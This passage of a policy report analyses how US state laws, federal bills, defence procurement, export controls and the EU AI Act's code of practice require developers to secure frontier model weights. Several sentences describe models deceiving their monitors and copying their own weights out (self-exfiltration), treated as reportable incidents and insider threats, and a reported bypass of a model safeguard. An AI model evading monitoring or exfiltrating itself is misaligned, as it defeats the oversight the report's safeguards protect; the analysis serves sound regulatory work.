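Illinois's main addition is the audit. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. It can see unredacted documents, and it must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers compliance with the framework section of the law, so an auditor can report that a developer broke its commitments about securing its weights, but has no mandate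 to report that those commitments were too weak.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that the changes brought the law closer to California's.

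The original RAISE Act was stricter in several ways that matter for weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says developers had to have their "safety and security protocol" independently audited every year and make the unredacted protocol available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights was a reportable incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. The National Law Review also lists theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights as reportable incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also replaced a definition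 of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold.

According to these accounts, New York gave up much of its ability to find and punish weak security, but they do not establish that it also gave up a minimum security standard. A duty to write a protocol and have it audited is still a duty to publish a framework unless the law also sets a standard the protocol must meet.

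New York kept a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the amended article has a section on rulemaking. The office could perhaps use that section to demand more detail about security. A rule requiring particular controls would be harder to defend, because the statute only requires developers to describe what they do. Private developers must also tell the office who owns 5 percent or more of the company. This disclosure would at least identify whom to check for the investor background checks in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

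### Reporting a theft

Under all three state laws, a developer must report that someone has accessed, modified or exfiltrated its weights without authorisation only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The developer would not have to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and used them in its own laboratories without hurting anyone. If somebody later used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer would have to report the theft, provided it could connect the injury to its weights. By then the report would do little to help other developers that the same attackers had targeted.

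Each law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a theft of weights that has not yet injured anyone, however dangerous the model.

The laws' reporting rules are stricter for models than for human thieves. Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around their monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even if nobody was hurt, a developer might therefore have to report a model that tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, but not a spy who tricked the monitors and copied the weights there.

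Legislatures had a reason to limit reporting, since large companies have many minor security lapses and reports about them could overwhelm an agency. But SB 1047 limited reporting less drastically, by requiring a report only when a theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The original RAISE Act took a similar approach.

### How much the penalties matter

For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least ten times as high. SB 53 has no provision counting each day of a violation separately, so a developer that ignored one promise for a year might face a single penalty.

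The new penalties are easier to impose, however. Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for failing to follow its framework, whereas SB 1047 would have required harm, theft or an imminent risk to public safety. If a large developer were publicly found to have left its weights less secure than it promised, the embarrassment would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The print dated 22 July would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework much like the states'. Under section 4(a)(2)(G), the framework must describe how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The bill leaves out the states' reference to internal or external parties.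 The omission probably doesn't affect whether the provision covers theft by an employee, but it makes the provision easier to read as covering a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

The bill covers developers that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would therefore cover some heavily funded companies that the state laws do not cover because their sales are modest, but not a laboratory with no sales. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

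Its rules on theft are much stricter than the states'. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed. All frontier developers, large or small, would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that it had happened. The definition may be too broad, since an employee who opened a folder of weights without permission but copied nothing would trigger a report. Some reports would reveal real attacks early, but many would contain nothing useful.

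Developers that violated the framework or reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation, and courts could order them to comply. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their frameworks, and the auditors would have access to staff, systems and documents.

### From published framework to baseline

Section 3(b) could make the FRONTIER Act much stronger than the state laws. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations would have to address every topic in section 4(a), including the security of weights. The Under Secretary would review them at least once a year and update them where necessary.

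Suppose the regulations required every large developer to commit in its framework to preventing any single person from moving a complete copy of the weights. Section 4(a) would require the developer to follow its framework, so letting one engineer move the weights alone would break federal law. Congress would have created a security baseline without writing any security measures into the statute, and the Under Secretary could strengthen that baseline as attacks and defences changed.

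This reading has some support in the text. The bill defines a framework as the developer's "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so minimum requirements for frameworks would naturally apply to the protocols themselves, not only to how the developer describes them. Section 3(e) separately allows regulations on the format and procedure of publications, so section 3(b) would add little if it covered only those.

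But a developer could argue for a narrower reading. Section 4(a) requires the framework to include "information relating to" how the developer secures its weights, so the minimum requirements might cover only what information the framework must contain. For example, the regulations could require a developer to state how many people have access to the weights, without limiting the number. A developer that objected to a costly control could ask a court to rule that the Under Secretary had gone beyond the statute.

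The link between the regulations and the penalties is also weak. The penalties are for violations of section 4, but section 4(a), which lists the requirements for a framework, does not mention the regulations under section 3(b). To penalize a breach of the regulations, the government would have to argue that a framework that does not meet them also violates section 4(a). This argument is plausible, since the regulations would otherwise have little effect, but one added sentence in the bill would make it unnecessary.

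Even on the stronger reading, the content of the baseline would depend on who was Under Secretary. An Under Secretary could satisfy the bill with a short rule that repeated the statute's general language. Developers would also have only about six months to adapt to the regulations, or less if these came out late, because their frameworks would be due a year after enactment.

### Verification and emergency orders

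The FRONTIER Act contains two other powers that could affect security. The first applies to "very large" developers, those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess at least every six months whether their protections were adequate. Unlike the yearly audit, this assessment could find a developer's security inadequate even if the developer had kept all its promises.

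The bill's standard for adequate mitigation is odd for security, however, because it accepts mitigation if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass with poorly protected weights, even if better protection were cheap. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about any recommendations, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations.

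The second power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model if that work posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could define the restriction by reference to "specified safeguards or security measures", for instance by forbidding a company to run a model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary could use this power to impose particular security measures on one company quickly, but the government would have to know about the weakness before a thief used it.

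### The June discussion draft

Seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, put their names to a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its wording on the security of weights, in section 111(a)(2)(G), is the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and it also relies on a published framework. It uses the states' revenue threshold of $500 million. Developers would have to report theft of weights or unauthorised access to them even if nobody was harmed, but would have 15 days to do so. The maximum penalty would again be $1 million per violation per day.

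The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks. Licensed verification organisations would check whether large developers followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. The draft would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and have it write voluntary guidelines on matters such as model tampering and data-centre security.

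Section 321 would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on the protocols that protect model weights and whether existing protections are sufficient. The office would not audit each developer, and no developer would have to change anything because of the study. The report could still help Congress by giving it an official assessment of current practice before it decides what to require. The FRONTIER Act has no such study, and the only report it requires from the office is about the market for verification organisations.

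### Status and the future of the state laws

As of early October 2026, neither federal text appears to have become law. The June text is labelled a discussion draft, and the July print of the FRONTIER Act still has blanks for the bill number and the committee. An earlier Senate bill, S.5616, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. California's is therefore the only one of these published-framework duties in force.

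Congress could preempt, or override, the state laws. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The June draft would preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but for only three years, according to Trahan's office. If "development" includes storing the finished weights securely, no state could impose its own minimum security standard during those years.

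Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no end date, but its scope is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, including reporting the theft of weights. Most of what the three state laws require falls into these areas. Because the section says "new", it may not cover SB 53, which is already in force. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, but a developer could reply that the section forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them.

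A state law that only required developers to protect their weights, as SB 1047 did, would not clearly fall into any of the three areas. On a literal reading, the FRONTIER Act would therefore displace states' disclosure rules but let states set substantive security standards. A state would have trouble checking compliance with those standards, though, because it could not require developers to report thefts, publish their practices or submit to an outside audit. Developers would probably also argue that a state standard conflicted with whatever minimum the Under Secretary had set.

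## What has the US government required through procurement and export controls?

The federal government can impose security measures on AI developers without a general AI law, because it already controls what its agencies buy and what companies may export. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it acquires. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Neither step appears to have produced a federal rule now in force on how developers must guard their weights.

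### The defence authorisation act

The procurement provision is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to amend the department's procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it.

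The requirements will apply to any company with a contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. They will therefore cover a cloud company that only stores the weights, whereas the state laws apply only to developers. The protected assets include source code, training data, details of algorithms and "numerical parameters (including model weights)".

The framework has to address insider threats, supply-chain risks such as poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or unintended exposure of AI systems. The wording on insiders refers only to risks to and by the Defense Department's own workforce, so it doesn't expressly mention a developer's engineer who sells the weights. But the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, and the wording on theft applies regardless of who the thief is. The department could therefore still require contractors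 to run insider-threat programmes.

Security must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. For the most capable AI, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal term for government systems that handle matters such as intelligence, weapons and classified information. The state laws contain no such benchmark. In RAND's scheme, the closest levels are probably SL4 and SL5, although national security systems vary and the department has some discretion over what counts as "similar".

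Other clauses could weaken the resulting security requirements. The Secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and must tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's task. The extra requirements for highly capable systems should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software, though they may include parts specific to AI. That preference suits weights poorly, because a measure such as a tight limit on outgoing data protects large weight files much better than it would protect a small program.

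### How certification works

Section 1513 requires the department to build on its existing schemes as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it uses to check whether contractors protect the government information they hold. According to Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live*, the rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025. Each contract that involves such information states the CMMC level the contractor needs. A company cannot win the contract or have it extended unless a government database shows that it has a current status at that level. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

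| Level | Information the contractor holds | Required protection | Who assesses it | Assessment since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information provided by or generated for the government under a contract | Basic safeguards, such as limiting access to authorised users | The contractor | Same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract | The contractor only |
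| 3 | The most sensitive controlled unclassified information | Level 2 plus further controls | The department's own assessors | Contracts may not require it |

NIST SP 800-171 lists security controls that a contract can require to protect sensitive government information on contractors' systems. Verna counts 110 of them in *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*. They cover areas such as access control, system monitoring and incident response.

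CMMC currently does little to protect a frontier model's weights because it applies to the government's information. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with its own money and data, then sells access to the Defense Department, normally holds no government information in its weights. The developer might need a high CMMC level for a server that stores military documents and none for the server that stores the model. Contracts that only buy commercially available off-the-shelf items are also exempt. Section 1513 would require contractors to protect the weights themselves.

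### A scheme on hold

The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The section only required the department to update Congress by 16 June 2026. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took almost six years to reach contracts. The department doesn't appear to have published a framework or a contract rule under section 1513 yet.

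The department has suspended much of the independent checking that the new framework could have relied on. Outside assessments at Level 2 were due to become widespread on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the department put them on hold indefinitely. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* quotes the department's complaint of "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* gives an example from a congressional hearing on 18 November, when the pause was still in force. A company with five employees was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems.

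Contractors must still apply the NIST controls. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that the Pentagon will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government assessments. A contractor that lies about its security to win a contract risks a fraud case. Even honest self-assessments can miss weaknesses that an outsider would find, and section 1513 does not itself require an outside assessment.

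The argument about cost is weaker for frontier developers than for small manufacturers. An assessment costing fifty times that quote, or $10 million, would still be modest next to the cost of training a leading model. The department could therefore keep self-assessment for small suppliers and require independent assessment of companies that hold the weights of the most capable models. Section 1513 seems to allow this, since it calls for requirements that vary with the risk and the task.

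Other recent procurement rules do not require developers to secure model weights. The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, issued a contract clause for large language models in September 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when government data goes into or comes out of the model, and its security duties concern that data. In May the Defense Department proposed a rule that would require many more contractors to disclose foreign ownership. This could help with the investor checks in RAND's SL4 benchmark, but National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) notes that the rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, which probably include most frontier models.

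### Why a purchase condition reaches only sellers

A purchase condition binds a company only if it takes the contract, so a developer that finds the security requirements too expensive can sell to other customers instead. The government can also end the relationship. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, the administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026, after the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Section 1513 no longer applies to a developer that loses its defence contracts in such a dispute, even though its weights are still just as valuable to a thief.

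Section 1513 covers only systems the department has acquired, so even a developer that sells to the department may have weights the section leaves out. It does not cover a developer's newest model while that model is still in testing, even though it may be far more capable than anything on sale. This is a serious gap, because an intelligence service would probably want the newest model most.

The framework would also need to settle which copies of a purchased model the requirements cover. A developer might run one copy for the Defense Department in an isolated government data centre and another for the public on ordinary servers. The weights are identical, so protecting only the first copy would achieve little. The department could argue that the definition, which includes "all associated components" of a system it acquires, covers the second copy too. The developer could reply that the requirements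 must be narrowly tailored to the system it supplies.

If a defence contractor builds a developer's model into its own product, the developer may have no agreement with the department. The department would then have to make the contractor pass the requirements on to its suppliers, and a developer with plenty of other customers might refuse them.

Crowell & Moring expects section 1513 to affect the wider market anyway, because the department buys so much that its requirements may become de facto industry standards. This is plausible for measures such as centralising copies of the weights and hardening servers, which a developer has little reason to undo for other customers. It is less likely for measures that slow research, which a developer would want to confine to the systems the department uses.

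Section 6601 of the same act also directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Any developer could use this guidance, including those that sell nothing to the government, but the guidance alone would not require them to do anything.

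### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls can apply to a developer whether or not it sells to the government. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item to certain destinations or recipients. The controls also apply inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also made security standards a condition of storing the weights abroad. A developer that kept every copy in the United States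 would not have had to meet these requirements.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still called this a "non-enforcement policy". The storage standards therefore never became a security baseline in practice.

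### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter about Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, describes an order not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. In the letter, Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

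The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, including those in the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

According to the Reuters report, Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The government believed there was a way to bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The dispute was about misuse through the developer's service, so better protection of the stored weights would not have resolved it.

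The department relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates to 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", though S&P Global (2026) called the outcome a partial reversal.

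### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown objected that the department had long held, in three advisory opinions still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The firm added that a pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it. A customer of Anthropic also sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

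The objection about remote access would not apply to a licence requirement for sending the weights themselves abroad, because the recipient would get the files, as with other controlled technology. The department would still have to show that its powers covered the weights, but it would not have to treat a customer's question to a chatbot as an export.

The procedure was also unusual. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires when the government identifies an emerging technology. The four, who included Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export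 control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters did not require one.

A private letter can take effect within hours, which would help if the government discovered that a developer was about to send weights to an unsafe place. But other developers learn little from it about what they should do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), had offered them a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other powers to impose a licence requirement. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned that companies that did not follow the voluntary path now knew the department had "tools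 at our disposal".

### Controlling recipients and guarding weights

Export controls determine who may receive the weights, but a thief can take them without applying for a licence. The engineer in the earlier example can read the weight files directly and copies them to sell. If she is American, the rules on deemed exports do not restrict her access. A foreign colleague might need a licence for the same job, even if he could only run the model through approved software. If the engineer sells the files to a foreign buyer, she probably breaks export law, but it's much less clear that her employer has exported anything by leaving the files open to her. A duty to guard the weights would instead concern whether employees could copy them, whatever their nationality.

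Export controls give a developer some reason to improve its security. To comply, it needs good records of who has access to the weights, and access controls that keep unlicensed people out. These measures help against careless sharing and some insiders, but a foreign intelligence service could still get past them by taking over a licensed employee's account.

The government can also demand better security directly by granting a licence only to companies that guard the weights in a particular way. The AI Diffusion Rule did something like this for storage abroad. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also relied on safeguards, and it mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards. Axios reported that it was not clear how the company had addressed the government's concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covered the protection of weights. Four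 days later Anthropic no longer needed a licence, so the department could no longer impose such conditions through one.

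## What do the EU AI Act and its code of practice require?

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, requires developers to secure the most capable models, whether or not they have a government contract or an export licence. Under Article 55(1)(d), as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains in much more detail what developers should do.

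### The duty in the Act

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it can cover a well-funded company with few sales.

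The article does not mention weights, list any controls or specify which attackers the protection must stop. On its own, it is close to a reasonableness standard, and a developer and a regulator could argue over "adequate" much as they would have argued over "reasonable" under SB 1047. Recital 115, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that the protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). Recitals help courts interpret an article but do not create duties.

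The duty concerns the model, wherever the developer keeps it. If a company serves its European customers from one data centre and stores another copy of the weights in Virginia, nothing in Article 55(1)(d) suggests that the second copy is exempt. A European rule could therefore improve security in American data centres. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code might shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

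### What it means to sign the code

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its Safety and Security chapter. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the code, which the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed as adequate for this purpose. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show in another way that their protection is adequate. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways.

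Signing the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. According to the chapter's stated objectives, even following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 55(2), developers may also rely on the code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard linked to the Act.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list either. Many of the 21 probably have no model that the Safety and Security chapter covers, since the Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

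Article 55(1)(d) still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. If the Commission had to decide whether Meta's security was adequate, it would probably compare Meta's measures with the code, because it has no other official description of adequate security. Meta could argue that a voluntary code cannot set a legal minimum for companies that rejected it, but it would still have to explain why its own measures were adequate.

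### Which attackers a developer must plan for

In Commitment 6 of the chapter, signatories promise to protect their models well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The promise lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Measure 6.1 requires the developer to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, which must include non-state external threats and insider threats. The glossary describes non-state external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's description of an OC3 attacker, with euros in place of dollars. The code's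 minimum goal is therefore roughly SL3, though the code doesn't use that name.

The glossary defines insider threats unusually broadly. They include senior managers, disgruntled researchers and industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, as well as accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out. Unlike the US state laws, the code therefore makes it clear that developers must guard against self-exfiltration.

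The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the developer's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A company whose model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the developer itself decides which actors to expect, and the code does not specify which capabilities should lead it to expect an attack by a state.

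### Meeting the goal, and when

Measure 6.2 requires the developer to implement appropriate measures to meet its Security Goal, including the controls in Appendix 4. Adopting every listed control is therefore not enough to meet the goal if a criminal syndicate could still easily reach the weights.

The same measure lets a developer phase in the controls as the model's capabilities grow. This makes sense early in training, when the weights may be no more useful to a thief than those of a model anyone can download. But the code sets no timetable, and capabilities can grow faster than a company can rebuild its security. A developer that waited for an alarming test result before starting to install confidential computing might need many months to catch up.

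Measure 4.2 of the code limits this danger. A developer may continue to develop a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before they do. A developer that could not secure a dangerous model in time would have to pause. The developer decides what counts as acceptable, using criteria it must justify in writing.

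### The controls in Appendix 4

Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with a default control for achieving it. The first group covers ordinary corporate security: multi-factor authentication, separate guest networks, phishing filters, rules on portable drives and regular software updates. These would help defend against several of the simpler attacks in RAND's catalogue.

The second group protects unreleased weights directly.

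| Objective | Default control |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal register of the devices and places that hold the weights |
| Prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access controls on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged one |
| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip in the computer) |
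| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data after the power goes off |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", in protected hardware that can prove what software it is running |
| Prevent physical access | Entry to data centres only for staff who need it, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices |

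The register helps a company keep track of copies it might otherwise forget and leave unprotected, such as one on a researcher's server. The objective covers copies "across all devices and locations", which could include copies that customers hold. If it does, a signatory would have to keep track of the weights it gives to customers, which neither SB 1047 nor the state laws clearly require. The customers would still have no duty under the code.

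Developers must use confidential computing, the main defence for weights in use, only "as appropriate". The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer could not skip the control merely because it was inconvenient. But it could argue that the control is not necessary against the attackers in its Security Goal. If the goal includes only criminals and insiders, that argument has some support, because RAND placed confidential computing at SL4, a security level meant for stronger attackers.

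The third group concerns interfaces, the software through which people and programs reach the weights. A developer has to explicitly authorise each person and program and check these permissions at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams the day after a check could keep her access for half a year. A security team or an automated tool must review the interfaces for flaws, and the developer must harden them against exfiltration. The code mentions limits on outgoing data only as an example of such hardening.

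The developer must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, but the code sets no maximum. Appendix 4 omits RAND's SL3 rules against reading the weight files directly or taking sensitive steps alone. The engineer in the earlier example could therefore have direct read access without breaching any listed control, if few colleagues had it too. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could still object that the Security Goal must cover insiders and that one insider could steal the model.

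A fourth group of requirements covers insiders. Developers must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability, and train staff to recognise and report suspicious behavior. To reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, they must run models in sandboxes, closed environments that separate a model from the rest of the company's systems. They must also check training data for signs of tampering.

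The last group of controls checks whether the others work. It includes frequent attempts by testers to break in, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the code does not explain. Developers must run monitoring tools on all networks and devices and have a security team to respond to alerts. The code requires independent reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate". A company that trusts its own experts may never invite an outside reviewer, whereas the Illinois law will require a yearly independent audit.

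### Replacing a listed control

Measure 6.2 also lets a developer replace any default control, for example one that does not suit its computer systems, but only with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

Suppose a developer runs its model on 20,000 servers and does not want to manage encryption keys on 20,000 separate chips. It instead keeps the keys in a few hardware security modules (dedicated, tamper-resistant devices), which let a server decrypt the weights only after the server has proved its identity. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. The developer can argue that a thief who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer would get only encrypted files.

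The AI Office might ask what would happen if an intruder took over an administrator's account and registered their own machine as an approved server. The developer has a good answer if a second administrator must approve every new machine, but the substitute looks weaker if one administrator can do it alone. Saving the keys in a file on the server that stores the weights would clearly fail to meet the objective, because anyone who broke into that server would get both the keys and the weights.

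### What the developer has to justify

Under Measure 7.3, the developer's "Model Report" to the AI Office must describe the Security Goal and all the security measures in place. It must also explain how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. If the developer has replaced a default control, it must justify the alternative. In the example above, it would have to explain why the hardware security modules protect the weights.

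The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It must include any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an updated report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore gets much more information than California's attorney general gets under SB 53.

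The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases the model. It may also send the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report on time and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed but need not contain the detailed account of security. The AI Office might therefore not learn how a developer protects a new model until three weeks after the launch.

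A developer could also use a model internally for months before any Model Report is due. The AI Office would have some information during that time, because signatories must share an unredacted framework that describes, at a high level, the security they would need at each level of risk. They must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and share it within five business days of confirming it. But the framework is much less specific than the report.

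### How the draft changed

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the changes as "significant streamlining". The third draft contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a company is keeping a commitment, and told companies not to expect any in the final version. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

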